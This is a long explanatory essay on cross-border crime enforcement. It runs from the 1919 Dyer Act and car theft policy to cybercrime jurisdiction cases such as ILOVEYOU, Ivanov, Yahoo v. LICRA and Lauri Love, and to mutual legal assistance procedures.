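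The fall in thefts per car is more relevant to deterrence, but a lot else changed between 1921 and 1952. Savitz summarises a study that compared 100 boys held in a state institution for car theft with 50 who had no record of delinquency. Nearly all the boys in both groups wanted a car, but only six of the thieves had one at home, compared with all of the other boys. If that pattern held more widely, the spread of car ownership would have reduced joyriding even without federal law. The theft rate also began climbing again after a low of 3.7 thefts per 1,000 cars in 1949.

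A better test would compare thefts in cities near state lines with thefts in similar cities farther from them, before and after 1919. The Act made the most difference where thieves could easily leave the state, so if it deterred them, thefts should have fallen more in the cities near state lines, which national totals cannot show.

Car thieves in Detroit ran little risk of conviction. They took 11,259 cars in 1928. Fewer than 10% of the thefts led to an arrest, and only a quarter of the people arrested were convicted. Assuming one arrest per theft, at most 2.5% of thefts ended in a conviction. Federal convictions were also few compared with the number of thefts. The Bureau secured 2,123 Dyer Act convictions nationwide in 1929, while Detroit and Los Angeles alone had reported about 22,000 thefts the year before. Most of those cars probably never left their state, so the comparison gives only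 a sense of scale, not a federal conviction rate.

The Bureau's work is also difficult to separate from everyone else's, since nearly all its Dyer Act cases came from local officials. If a constable found a car, an insurer identified it and a federal agent interviewed the owner, all three could reasonably count the case as a success. The Bureau deserves credit only for the cases that would have failed without it, and nobody recorded how many there were. The Bureau probably made the most difference when the car, the driver and the witnesses were in different states.

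### Cases the Bureau did not pursue

Dyer Act cases made up 43.74% of the Bureau's convictions in 1922. By 1929 they accounted for 2,123 of 3,950 convictions, or 54%. Another 457 that year were under the Mann Act, so two laws about interstate travel produced almost two-thirds of the total.

These cases were attractive partly because local police had already done much of the work. By the time an agent heard about a stolen car, a local officer had usually found it and might also be holding the driver. Agents had no such help with the Osage murders, in which some local officials were complicit. A murder investigation that took years would have added one conviction to the annual total, the same number as a case against a teenager caught in a stolen car.

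Richman and Seo point out that the Bureau had other matters "crying out" for attention. Their comparison makes a good case that the Bureau's incentives were wrong, but it does not prove that car theft cases took agents away from the Osage investigation. Without those cases, the Bureau might have been even smaller, and it would still have needed help from hostile local officials.

### Joyriders in federal prison

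When Congress passed the Act, most experts thought of the car thief as a professional who worked in a gang and would fear a long sentence. *The 1919 Dyer Act and the Curbing of Automobile Theft* describes how this view began to change in the late 1920s, when a few states passed laws that distinguished theft for profit from a young person's joyride. The federal law did not, so a boy who took a car for the evening and drove it into the next state committed the same crime as a member of a theft ring. The Attorney General, Hoover and President Roosevelt received letters complaining of harsh treatment of juveniles.

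In 1946 car thieves were the largest group in federal prisons, at 21.8% of all prisoners. Ten years later, 1,456 of the 2,637 federal prisoners under 21 were there for car theft, including 444 of the 799 under 17. Savitz also reports that federal sentences for car theft averaged 28.8 months, compared with 20 months in the states. Federal courts may have received more serious cases, which would explain some of that difference, but it would not easily explain why the federal average was 13.8 months in North Dakota and 52.3 in northern Oklahoma.

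In 1955, a Senate subcommittee criticized "excessive" convictions under the Act and argued that Congress had never meant it to cover joyriding juveniles. Two years later, the Supreme Court nevertheless adopted a broad definition of "stolen", which left prosecutors to decide whom not to charge.

In 1970 the Justice Department adopted a policy of giving up most cases against individual thieves and concentrating on organised rings. *Crimes Involving Property*, part of its current manual for prosecutors, generally rules out federal charges for joyriding, for anyone under 18, and for most offenders aged 18 to 20 who have no record of repeated offending. It makes exceptions where there are signs of a ring or where the aim is to return a young offender to state authorities. Federal prosecutors may charge an older offender acting alone in an exceptional case, such as the theft of a bulldozer, if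 the state has a good reason for being unable to prosecute successfully. Congress could have written these limits into the offence in 1919. Because it did not, whether thousands of young people faced federal charges depended on the discretion of individual prosecutors.

### What happened when federal prosecutors stepped back

The 1970 policy assumed that the jurisdictions where the cars were stolen would want to prosecute the cases the federal government dropped. *Surveys of Dyer Act Referrals* (Graae, White and O'Leary, 1978) tested this assumption by following cases from September and October 1977.

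The paper opens with a newspaper story from Fairfield, Alabama. Two police officers there noticed a Cadillac with Massachusetts license plates, learned that it had been reported stolen more than a month earlier, and arrested the driver. The police spoke to the owner but wanted written confirmation from Massachusetts before holding the driver any longer. After four days without it, they released him and gave him back the car. The confirmation arrived later. A sergeant said that they could not have charged the man anyway unless the owner came to Alabama.

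The wider results were nearly as bad. Graae and colleagues examined 1,922 cases in which police had found a car stolen in another state and recorded it in a national computer system. Police arrested 651 people in these cases, but the researchers could confirm a prosecution for only 93. This is a minimum, because they did not follow another 196 people whom the state of arrest had charged and kept. Police there suggested that only a fraction of those cases went to prosecution. Of the 471 people in the FBI's files for the same two months, federal prosecutors kept the cases of 78, referred 194 to state or local authorities, and did neither for the other 199.

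The cost of travel seems to have had little effect on which suspects local authorities brought back. Those they brought back had been an average of 644 miles away, and those they left behind had been 645 miles away. Prosecutors mentioned weak evidence and uncooperative victims much more often than the cost of transport. They also gave car theft a low priority, particularly in places with a lot of other crime. Jurisdictions with the lowest crime rates brought back 48% of their suspects, and the rest brought back 24%. A federal law allowed the US Marshals to transport suspects under 21 at federal expense, but 81 of the 90 prosecutors the researchers asked had never heard of it.

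This is some of the best evidence that federal enforcement had been doing something the states would not do themselves. However, the study has no comparable figures from before 1970, and its sample included very few cars from New York, Chicago and other large cities. It also does not show that every dropped case deserved prosecution. But the dispute over juveniles had been about whether federal prosecutors should take these cases at all, and the study suggests that once they stopped, many offenders, including adults, were not prosecuted anywhere.

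### Is overlap a problem?

Erin Blondel, a legal scholar at Columbia University, defends overlapping state and federal powers in *The Structure of Criminal Federalism*. States handle everyday public safety, and the federal government acts as a "backstop" for the cases that inevitably go wrong. Federal law must cover many of the same crimes as state law because nobody knows in advance which cases a state will mishandle. In Fairfield, for instance, a federal prosecutor could have charged the driver without waiting for either state.

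Critics fear that such broad powers let the federal government take over. Blondel answers that it prosecutes fewer than 5% of felonies and that its share has stayed small for at least a century, even as Congress added crimes. *The Underfederalization of Crime* (Stacy and Dayton, 1997) finds that the federal share of criminal enforcement had declined fairly steadily since the 1930s. The two accounts differ on the trend, but both contradict the idea that adding federal crimes necessarily enlarges the federal role.

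Federal enforcement can focus on the wrong cases even if it handles only a small share of all cases. The Bureau's work on stolen cars in the 1920s hardly fits Blondel's view that the federal system is good at concentrating resources on difficult matters. Blondel's article also recommends that the Justice Department put less emphasis on the number of cases, which would have been good advice for Hoover's Bureau. The federal system's small size did not help the 444 people under 17 who were in federal prison for car theft in 1956.

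Overlap also did less visible harm to the supervision of police. Richman and Seo argue that the Bureau's partnership with city and county forces strengthened those forces and weakened state governments, and that this helps explain why American police have gone so long without meaningful oversight. If local police had needed their state government's help to pursue a thief across a border, the state could have attached conditions, but the Bureau offered that help and asked for little in return. However, policing had been local since colonial times, so at most the Dyer Act reinforced an existing arrangement.

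### Making stolen cars easier to trace

Police can recover a stolen car, and prosecutors can prove that it was stolen, only if they can identify its owner. State title laws provided a record of the owner, but that record is useful only if it can be matched to a particular car, and thieves can change license plates in minutes.

The vehicle identification number, or VIN, is a more permanent link between the record and the car. The car-auction association NAAA says federal rules required one on every new passenger car from 1969 but at first let each manufacturer choose its own format. Since 1980 all manufacturers have had to use the same 17-character format. This made it easier for an officer in one state to check a car from another without knowing how its maker numbered its vehicles. The insurers' reference book had addressed the same problem decades earlier.

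Thieves can avoid a check on the whole car by taking it apart, so the Motor Vehicle Theft Law Enforcement Act of 1984 led to rules requiring manufacturers to put identifying numbers on the major parts of certain models. Workshops that dismantle stolen cars, known as chop shops, must then either risk someone tracing the parts or commit a federal crime by removing the numbers. The Justice Department divides enforcement among several agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration pursues manufacturers that fail to mark parts, while the FBI investigates people who remove the numbers or run chop shops.

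The 1984 Act also widened the offence of receiving a stolen car. The Justice Department's *Motor Vehicle And Aircraft Theft* records that the earlier version applied to cars "moving as" interstate commerce. Now the car need only have crossed a state or national border after the theft. Prosecutors no longer have to argue that a car left in a dealer's garage for months is still part of interstate commerce.

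Parts marking is likely to affect mainly professional thieves, who steal cars to sell them or their parts, because a marked car can still be driven away. These thieves accounted for only 8% of the thefts in the 1960s prisoner survey, so total theft figures would be a poor way to measure the effect. Marking also depends on police and buyers checking the numbers.

Congress returned to car theft after a carjacking in Maryland in September 1992. Two men forced Pamela Basu out of her car, and she died after she was caught in the seatbelt and dragged for more than a mile. Coyle (1996), in *The Anti Car Theft Act of 1992*, reports that a bill that had been dormant for almost a year then became law within weeks. The law made armed carjacking a federal crime, although every part of the attack on Basu was already a crime in Maryland. Coyle notes that some people blamed carjacking on better anti-theft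 devices, which made it harder to steal an empty car. If they were right, these devices could reduce theft while making some of the remaining thefts more dangerous. But there was little data at the time on whether carjacking was rising or why.

### Making cars harder to steal

Many cars used to be very easy to steal. In the prisoner survey, 76% of the stolen cars had been unlocked, and 43% had a key in the ignition. In 1964, police and insurers ran a campaign in Boston and San Francisco, using television, radio and parking meters to urge drivers to lock their cars and take their keys. Thefts in Boston still rose by 18%, compared with 25% in large cities across the country. The campaign may have helped a little, but figures from one city are weak evidence.

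An engine immobiliser automatically prevents a car from starting unless it detects the right electronic code, usually from a chip in the key. The European Union required one in every new car from 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) used this rule to estimate the device's effect on car theft. An earlier version of the paper, *The engine immobilizer*, describes the data, which covered thefts of individual car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008.

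Simply comparing cars with and without immobilisers would be misleading. Before the rule, manufacturers might have fitted them first to the models thieves targeted most, which would make the device look less effective than it was. Careful owners might also have been more likely to buy one, which would make it look more effective. The rule largely removed these choices for new cars, so the researchers could use a car's year of manufacture to help separate the effect of the device from the reasons for fitting it.

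They also had to deal with displacement, because a thief who cannot start a new car may take an older one instead. As an invented example, suppose that thieves would normally steal 500 new cars and 500 old ones, and that immobilisers cut thefts of new cars to 150 but push thefts of old cars up to 600. Thefts of new cars have fallen by 70%, but total thefts have fallen by only 25%, from 1,000 to 750. A study that looked only at protected cars would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

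Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that immobilisers reduced car theft by about 40%, after accounting for thefts that shifted to cars without the device. Their earlier version put the reduction at 50%, so the figure depends somewhat on the analysis. They calculate that preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars with immobilisers at €50 each, a total of €1,700, which they judge to be worth the cost. The estimate does not show whether some thieves turned to other crimes. Even so, it is much stronger evidence of prevention than the Bureau's statistics, because it compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

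### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Unlike Europe, the United States did not generally require immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia sold many cars there without them. In the early 2020s, social media videos showed teenagers how to steal some of these models. WYDaily (2024) reports that many people blamed the trend for a surge in car theft, but also that police agencies collect theft data differently and that national data on carjacking are scarce.

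The thefts fit the Dutch findings, since thieves concentrated on cars that lacked a cheap protection, but they are a weaker test. The cars were already vulnerable before the videos appeared, so the surge must also have depended on publicity. Nobody can tell from the total number of thefts how many an immobiliser would have prevented, or how many of the same teenagers would have stolen something else.

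State attorneys general later reached a settlement with the two companies over the missing devices. The settlement shows that states could act together against manufacturers without a new federal criminal law, though it is not evidence that thefts fell. Pursuing the companies was also much simpler than finding each thief, because they were easy to identify and had businesses in the United States. In Detroit in 1928, by contrast, police made no arrest in more than nine out of ten thefts.

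Requiring manufacturers to make cars harder to steal can reduce thefts without police having to work across state lines. The requirement takes years to have its full effect, because older cars stay on the road, and it does little to stop thieves who have the key or use force. Police are still needed for those cases, and for the rings that dismantle cars or ship them abroad. The evidence favours using both, with manufacturers responsible for preventing the easy thefts and federal investigators concentrating on organised crime across borders. It does not show how much policing a country could safely cut once its cars were harder to steal.

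## Who may prosecute or search when hacker, server and victim are in different countries?

A hacker can damage computers in dozens of countries without leaving home. Federal agents could follow a thief who drove a stolen car from Missouri into another state, but no police force has authority in every country where a hacker does damage. The victims' governments may be entitled to apply their own laws to him, but under the *Lotus* rule they can't arrest him or search his home unless his government agrees. Between 2000 and 2018, courts and prosecutors tried several ways around this problem, some of which caused new disputes.

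### A virus with no matching offence

On 4 May 2000 a computer virus began spreading in emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". Each infected machine sent out more copies, which overloaded company email systems around the world. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* puts the damage at up to $10 billion. Investigators soon suspected Onel de Guzman, a former student at a computer college in the Philippines. He said he might have released the virus by accident, but would not say whether he had written it.

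The Philippines had no law against hacking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*, investigators settled on a 1998 statute about the fraudulent use of credit cards, account numbers and passwords. Chief State Counsel Elmer Bautista decided that it did not apply. Pinsent Masons' *Lack of law for Love Bug case* quotes his reasoning that a hacker's intention is "not to defraud but to destroy files".

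Prosecutors dropped all the charges in August 2000, saying that some did not apply to hacking and that they lacked evidence for others. A better law might therefore still not have produced a conviction. The Philippines had passed an anti-hacking law by then, but Pinsent Masons' *Love Bug charges dropped* notes that it could not apply to earlier conduct. The law had been slow to arrive, and Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, reports that a bill on electronic commerce had been before the Philippine Congress for four years.

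Every country with infected computers could have claimed jurisdiction based on the effects there. But de Guzman was in the Philippines, and extradition normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries, so the gap in Philippine law protected him from American law too. Three years after the attack, the FBI was still trying to have him extradited, according to a Philippine police official in Philstar's *FBI still out to get virus man* (2003).

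### Bringing the suspects to Seattle

American investigators were more successful with two hackers from Chelyabinsk, in Russia. Alexey Ivanov and Vasily Gorshkov had broken into American banks, internet providers and online businesses, stolen credit card details, and demanded money from some of the victims. Ivanov identified himself in an email to one of the companies. FBI agents found his CV online and, posing as a security company called Invita, offered him work.

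The two men flew to Seattle in November 2000 for what they thought was a job interview. They had already shown their skills by breaking into a network the FBI had set up for them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington says Gorshkov told the undercover agents that the FBI could not get him in Russia. When they asked about credit cards, he said such questions were "better discussed in Russia". The agents arrested both men at the end of the meeting.

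The trick gave the United States custody of Ivanov without Russia's help. Ivanov then argued that American law did not apply to him, because he had been in Russia when he attacked the Online Information Bureau, a payment processor in Vernon, Connecticut. He had allegedly taken control of its network and asked for about $10,000 to make it secure. His emails travelled through a hacked computer in Washington State on their way to Connecticut.

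In its *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss* of December 2001, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut rejected Ivanov's argument for two separate reasons. The first was that the intended and actual harm both occurred in the United States. Ivanov was typing in Russia, but the company's computers were in Vernon, so he gained access to them there. By the same reasoning, the court found that he possessed the stolen card numbers in Connecticut before he moved anything to Russia, because he could copy, sell or destroy them once he had full control of the network.

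The second reason was that Congress had meant these laws to reach abroad. In 1996 it had extended the main hacking statute to computers used in "foreign" as well as interstate communication. A Senate report explained the change with two recent cases: a 16-year-old in Britain had hacked into an American military laboratory, and a young man in Buenos Aires had used Harvard's computers to reach NASA.

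The ruling went only a little beyond earlier law. The judge quoted the *Lotus* decision of 1927, which placed a collision's effects on a Turkish ship, and the same reasoning would easily place a break-in where the computer stood. The ruling also did not make future arrests easier, because Russian hackers could stay in Russia.

### Searching a computer in another country

A few days after the arrests, the FBI logged in remotely to the two men's computers in Russia. It had their passwords because the computer Gorshkov used at Invita recorded every key he pressed. The agents copied nearly 250 gigabytes of data, including more than 50,000 credit card numbers, and only then obtained an American search warrant to examine it. An American prosecutor said that Russia had ignored several requests for help, but *FSB Calls FBI Agent an Illegal Hacker*, in The Moscow Times, reports that the Russian prosecutor's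 office could not immediately confirm receiving them.

Gorshkov asked John Coughenour, a judge in Seattle, to exclude the data from his trial, but the judge refused. Brunker (2001) reports in *Judge OKs FBI hack of Russian computers* that Coughenour held that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, did not protect a foreigner's computers outside the United States. Coughenour also accepted that the agents had to hurry, because accomplices in Russia might have destroyed the evidence. When Gorshkov's lawyer objected that the search broke Russian law, the judge answered that Russian law did not apply to the agents' actions.

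That last answer left open whether the United States had exercised its power on Russian territory, because the judge only had to decide whether an American jury could see the evidence. If an FBI agent had flown to Chelyabinsk and copied the disks by hand without permission, he would plainly have broken the *Lotus* rule. The actual agents stayed in Seattle, but the computers they entered were in Russia.

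The FSB, Russia's security service, treated the copying as a crime. In August 2002 it opened a case against Michael Schuler, one of the agents, who faced up to five years in prison under Russian law. *Russians accuse FBI agent of hacking* (The Register, 2002) reports that sources in the service described the complaint as a way to assert Russian sovereignty. Russia could not arrest Schuler in Seattle, just as the FBI could not have arrested Gorshkov in Chelyabinsk. The FBI gave Schuler and a colleague an award for the investigation. Gorshkov received three years in prison and an order to repay nearly $700,000.

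In this case the FBI at least knew which country to ask. Investigators lack that information when criminals use the Tor network, which hides a computer's address by passing its traffic through several others. Police have responded by sending software that makes a suspect's computer reveal its real address or other data. Since December 2016, an American court rule has allowed a judge to issue a warrant for such a remote search when someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. The rule settles which American judge may sign the warrant, but many of the computers will turn out to be abroad.

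Ahmed Ghappour, a legal scholar, objected to this practice in *Searching Places Unknown* (2017). Police who don't know which country a computer is in can't ask that country for consent, and they may search on foreign soil without anyone having decided to. The other country could prosecute the officers, as Russia tried to do with Schuler, or mistake the intrusion for an attack by a foreign government. Ghappour's main complaint is that an investigator and a judge take these risks when they approve a warrant in an ordinary criminal case. They may in effect be making foreign policy, which neither is equipped to do. He wanted officials responsible for foreign relations to set limits on the tools and on the crimes that justify using them.

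A complete ban, which Ghappour did not propose, would let people prevent a search of a computer just by hiding its location. Much also depends on what the software does. A program that reports only a computer's address intrudes far less than one that copies everything on the disk, and investigators can use the address to learn which government to approach about the rest. The FBI's search in 2000 is harder to defend by that standard, although Russia had apparently been asked and the data might soon have disappeared.

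### A French order against an American website

The Love Bug and the Russian break-ins were crimes that almost any government would want to punish. In the same year, a French court tried to stop an American company from doing something that was legal in the United States.

Users of Yahoo's American website auctioned Nazi objects there. Displaying them was a crime in France, and people there could open the American site as easily as the French one. In April 2000 a French anti-racism group, LICRA, wrote to Yahoo's headquarters in California and threatened to sue if the sales did not stop within eight days, but it sued in Paris after five. In May the court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach from France.

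Yahoo replied that it had no technical means of complying fully. The court consulted three experts, whose findings appear in the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006). They concluded that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France from their internet addresses, as it already did to show them advertisements in French. Two thought that asking the remaining users for their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90%, but the third doubted that so many would answer honestly.

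In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it could face a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. Yahoo did not appeal in France. It asked a federal court in California to declare the orders unenforceable in the United States, and in 2001 the court agreed, because enforcing them would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

In 2006, a panel of eleven appeal judges dismissed Yahoo's case by six votes to five. Three of the six thought the California court had no power over the French groups. The other three thought it did, but that the dispute was too uncertain to decide because nobody knew whether France still considered Yahoo to be in breach. The remaining five judges thought the case was ready for a decision. The appeal court therefore never ruled on whether the French orders were enforceable or whether they violated the right to free speech.

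Eight of the judges agreed that an American court was extremely unlikely to collect the French penalty. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that compensate a private person, but they do not collect another government's fines. If the French court had charged Yahoo for every day from the deadline until the appeal decision, the total would have been roughly €27 million, and Yahoo could have avoided paying any of it by keeping its money out of France.

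In practice, the French groups got much of what they wanted. Early in 2001 Yahoo banned the sale of items that glorified hateful and violent groups, though users could still sell copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins. Yahoo insisted that the French orders had nothing to do with the change. The groups said they would not seek a penalty as long as the new policy remained, but they refused to give up the right to enforce the orders in France, where Yahoo had a subsidiary.

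### Does the internet need its own law?

Johnson and Post (1996) expected conflicts like this one. In *Law And Borders*, they argued that a website has no more effect on the country where its server stands than on any other country where people can open it. If Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans might visit it, then Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies on the same basis. Every site would have to obey every country's laws at once, and its owner would have no fair warning of which laws those were.

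Johnson and Post also doubted that such laws would work, because governments could not inspect all the data entering their territory and a determined user could pretend to be somewhere else. They proposed treating the internet as a separate place with its own law, made by the people who ran and used each part of it. In their view, governments should usually defer to those rules, much as they let churches and clubs govern themselves.

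Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that people online are still people in one country dealing with people in another. The country where their dealings cause harm has a legitimate interest in preventing it. It was also not new for several countries to regulate the same conduct. The US Supreme Court had applied American competition law to London reinsurers for acts that were legal in England, because the acts had substantial effects in the United States.

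He also distinguished laws that people can replace by agreement, such as rules for settling a contract dispute, from those they can't, such as criminal law. Online self-government makes sense for the first kind. Criminal law exists partly to protect people who aren't party to any such agreement. The payment processor in Connecticut, for example, didn't belong to any online community that could have made rules for Ivanov.

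Goldsmith argued that websites needn't fear having to obey every country's laws at once, because most countries can't enforce their laws against most of them. A government can punish people and seize assets on its territory, but it usually has no direct power over a foreign publisher with no people or assets there, though it can put pressure on local intermediaries such as internet providers and banks. A small American site can usually ignore French law, but a company with an office in France can't.

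The Yahoo case supports Goldsmith on the technical question. By 2000 Yahoo was identifying where its visitors were in order to sell advertising, although in 1996 it had been reasonable to think that websites could not do this. Imperfect filtering was still useful, since a court could accept a site that blocked most French visitors. Companies could also go further than a court required if removing something everywhere was cheaper than blocking it in one country, and that country's law could then determine what people saw in the rest of the world. When the French groups appealed against Yahoo's 2001 victory in California, a coalition of media organisations warned that enforcing such orders would push publishers towards "the lowest common denominator", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Court throws out Yahoo case over French Web restrictions* (2006).

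In *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, Post (2002) replied to Goldsmith that rules that work when a few transactions cross borders may not work when nearly all of them do. This is a good argument about publishing, where a small site may unknowingly break the laws of countries its owner has never thought about, but a much weaker one about break-ins. Ivanov did not need to know Connecticut law to realise that he should not threaten to destroy a company's computers. Even Johnson and Post had limited their proposal to rules that did not harm the vital interests of outsiders.

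In hacking cases, Goldsmith was right that states may apply their laws to harm from abroad. But his account of enforcement is less reassuring when applied to criminals. He pointed out that a website need only worry about countries where it has people or property, but a hacker can use the same fact to live where he is safe from enforcement.

### A suspect whom both countries could try

Britain was a haven for Lauri Love only in a limited sense, because it was willing to investigate him and often extradites its own citizens. American prosecutors accused him of breaking into the computers of the US Army, NASA, the Federal Reserve and others between October 2012 and October 2013 from his parents' home in England. He and his associates allegedly left back doors in the networks so that they could return for employees' personal data. An FBI informant was in the chat room where they discussed it.

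The FBI asked Britain's National Crime Agency for help, and British officers searched the house in October 2013. They found some of the stolen data on Love's computers, one of which was logged in to a chat room under a name the FBI had linked to him. Britain had a suspect, some evidence and suitable laws, but in June 2014 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to let the American case go first. Love faced charges in three American districts.

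His defence rested partly on the forum bar, a rule that Parliament had added to British extradition law in 2013. It applies if a substantial part of the alleged conduct took place in the United Kingdom. The judge must then decide whether extradition would be in the interests of justice, considering only these matters:

- where most of the harm occurred
- the interests of the victims
- any belief of a prosecutor that Britain is not the best place for the trial
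- whether the evidence could be available in Britain
- any delay that would result from choosing one country over the other
- the advantages of holding all the prosecutions in one country
- the suspect's connections with the United Kingdom

In *Love v USA*, a district judge thought the case for extradition was stronger because all the victims and more than twenty witnesses were American. On appeal in 2018, two senior judges in the High Court of Justice agreed that the place of the harm deserved great weight, and rejected a suggestion that the United States was claiming too much jurisdiction. But they thought the district judge had given too little weight to the possibility of a British trial. Most of the evidence was digital, and witnesses could appear by video.

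Love's health was the deciding factor. He had Asperger syndrome, severe depression and other conditions, and he depended heavily on his parents' care. The judges treated this as an unusually strong connection with the United Kingdom. They also thought there was a significant risk that he would become unfit to stand trial in America, in which case the victims would get no trial.

The judges also refused extradition on the ground that his physical and mental condition would make it oppressive. He was at high risk of suicide, and the isolation that American prisons would use to prevent it would probably make his illness worse. They accepted that he might face a sentence of about ten years.

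*The Forum Bar* (Min, 2018) notes that this was the first reported case in which the forum bar stopped an extradition. The case is hard to generalise from. The judges said that the hacker's nationality, long residence, studies and girlfriend would not have been enough, so a healthy British hacker might well have been sent to New Jersey for trial.

### Choosing between prosecutors

Love's case was unusual because a judge could compare the two countries. Most rules on competing claims either apply only after one state acts or call for talks between prosecutors.

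| Rule | What it requires | Does it choose a country? |
|---|---|---|
| British extradition law | A prosecution in Britain takes priority over extradition | Yes, if British prosecutors bring charges |
| British forum bar | A judge weighs the seven matters above | It can block extradition but can't start a British trial |
| Budapest Convention, Article 22 | Countries with competing claims consult "where appropriate" | Only if they agree |
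| Eurojust's guidelines | Prosecutors compare the practical merits of each country | No, they are advice |
| EU double jeopardy rule | A final verdict normally prevents another trial for the same acts | It favours whoever finishes first |

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that countries outside Europe may join. It requires members to make hacking and certain other computer offences crimes, which would have filled the gap in Philippine law. Under Article 22, a member must be able to prosecute offences committed on its territory. According to the treaty's explanatory report, this includes an attack on a computer in the country even if the attacker is elsewhere. Members must also be able to prosecute their own nationals for offences abroad if the conduct is a crime there, though they may opt out of this.

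Article 22 therefore gives the countries on both sides of a typical hacking case a claim to prosecute and ranks neither claim above the other. When claims overlap, members must consult "where appropriate" about the best place for a trial. According to the explanatory report, a member can delay or refuse consultation if it might harm an investigation. The article does not set a deadline or name anyone to decide if members disagree.

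Eurojust, the EU prosecutors' agency, gives more specific advice. Its guidelines, first published in 2003 and revised in 2016, start from a presumption that the trial should take place where most of the crime or most of the loss occurred. Prosecutors then consider where the suspects are, which country can obtain and use the evidence, what the victims need, and how far each investigation has progressed. They should not choose a country simply because its penalties are higher.

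The presumption is less helpful for hacking than for many other crimes. Suppose a man in Spain breaks into the accounts of 900 people in Germany and 100 in France. He acted in Spain but most of the losses were in Germany, so the choice has to depend on other considerations. Spain might be the best place to prosecute if he is in custody there and the police have his computer, while Germany might be best if most of the witnesses need to testify in person.

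EU law also requires national authorities to contact each other when they have good reason to think they are prosecuting the same person for the same acts. If they can't agree, they can ask Eurojust for a non-binding opinion. The double jeopardy rule gives them some reason to settle the matter early, because a quick conviction for a minor part of the case in one country could prevent a fuller trial in another.

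### When no state wants the case

Consultation can help two prosecutors who both want a case, but it can't make an unwilling one bring charges. The Budapest Convention addresses one common version of this problem, in which a country refuses to extradite someone solely because he is its own national. Article 22 requires that country to have jurisdiction to try him itself. Article 24 requires it to send the case to its prosecutors and report the result if the state that sought extradition asks it to. The prosecutors must treat the case like any comparable domestic one, so they can still decide that the evidence is too weak.

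These duties would not have helped the FBI if Gorshkov had stayed in Russia, which never joined the treaty. They also do not cover every refusal by one member to extradite to another. The second ground for refusing to extradite Love, that it would be oppressive because of his health, was unrelated to his nationality.

British law is meant to stop prosecutors from avoiding the choice. If they formally decide not to charge a suspect, for example because the evidence is weak or a prosecution would not be in the public interest, they can issue a certificate that stops the suspect from relying on the forum bar. In Love's case the CPS did not issue one or tell the court that Britain was the wrong place for a trial, and the High Court counted this slightly in his favour.

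Britain had already let one hacking suspect avoid trial both at home and in the United States. In October 2012 the Home Secretary refused to extradite Gary McKinnon, whom the United States accused of breaking into military computers, and two months later British prosecutors decided not to charge him. Most of the evidence and witnesses were in the United States, which had also been a reason to extradite him.

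The High Court wanted to avoid the same result with Love. His lawyer accepted that he should face trial in England, and the judges told the CPS that it "must now bend its endeavours to his prosecution", with American help. But the CPS still had to decide whether it could prove the case. The FBI's informant might refuse to testify in Britain, and an English court might be unable to compel him.

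## How does evidence cross borders, and how long does it take?

British prosecutors could expect the FBI to help them prove a case against Lauri Love, but in most cybercrime cases, companies with no stake in the outcome hold much of the evidence. An email provider can show who opened an account, where they logged in from and what they wrote, but the provider is often in a different country from the investigator. Requesting the evidence through that country's government, a process called mutual legal assistance, is slow, so some governments now let each other's investigators request it directly from the company.

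### Following one request

Suppose that someone breaks into a hospital's computers in Hamburg and demands a ransom from an email account with an American provider. The German police want to know who opened the account and what messages it contains. An American law of 1986, the Stored Communications Act, lets the provider give foreign police basic account records voluntarily, but generally forbids it to give them the messages. To get those, Germany must use mutual legal assistance:

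1. The German police ask their American counterparts to make the provider keep a copy of the account. The provider must keep it for 90 days, and the Americans can renew the demand.
2. A German prosecutor writes a request that describes the crime, identifies the account and explains why it probably contains evidence. A translator puts it into English.
3. Germany's central authority, the office that handles such requests, checks it and sends it to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department.
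4. American lawyers check the request against the treaty and American law. It must contain enough facts to give an American judge "probable cause" to believe that the messages are evidence of a crime. If it doesn't, the lawyers send questions back to Germany.
5. A federal prosecutor takes the request to a judge, who issues a search warrant, and an agent serves it on the provider.
6. The provider gives the data to American officials, who remove anything the warrant does not cover and send the rest to Germany's central authority. That office passes it to the prosecutor.

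In 2013 President Barack Obama's review group on intelligence estimated that requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average, and some much longer. A year later, the committee of countries that oversees the Budapest Convention found that requests typically took six to 24 months and that investigators abandoned many of them. The committee got that range from a questionnaire to governments, not from tracking individual cases. The European Commission was still using the ten-month figure in 2018.

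These figures are old, and more recent evidence is less precise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* says that requests for electronic evidence have increased dramatically, "straining resources and slowing response times", but gives no average response time. Ten months is a reasonable guide to how long the procedure has taken in the past, but it does not measure how long it takes in 2026.

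Delay can also destroy evidence. Suppose the Hamburg attacker connected to the email account through a rented server in a second country, and to that server through another in a third. Both hosting companies delete their login records after six months. If the American request takes ten months, the police learn about the first server four months after its records were deleted. They could not have asked the hosting company to preserve the records, because they did not know which company it was. If each answer took ten days, they could get records from the email provider and both hosting companies in a month.

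### Microsoft's server in Dublin

Even American investigators sometimes had trouble getting records from an American company. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the basic account information, which it kept in the United States, but refused to retrieve the emails, which were on a server in Dublin because the company stored mail near where customers said they lived.

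Both sides accepted that a Microsoft employee could copy the messages without leaving the United States. The government argued that the search would therefore take place in the United States, when Microsoft gave the emails to government agents. Microsoft argued that copying a customer's private messages in Dublin was a search in Dublin, and that the 1986 Act gave American judges no power to order a search there. Ireland told the courts that it would consider a treaty request as quickly as it could.

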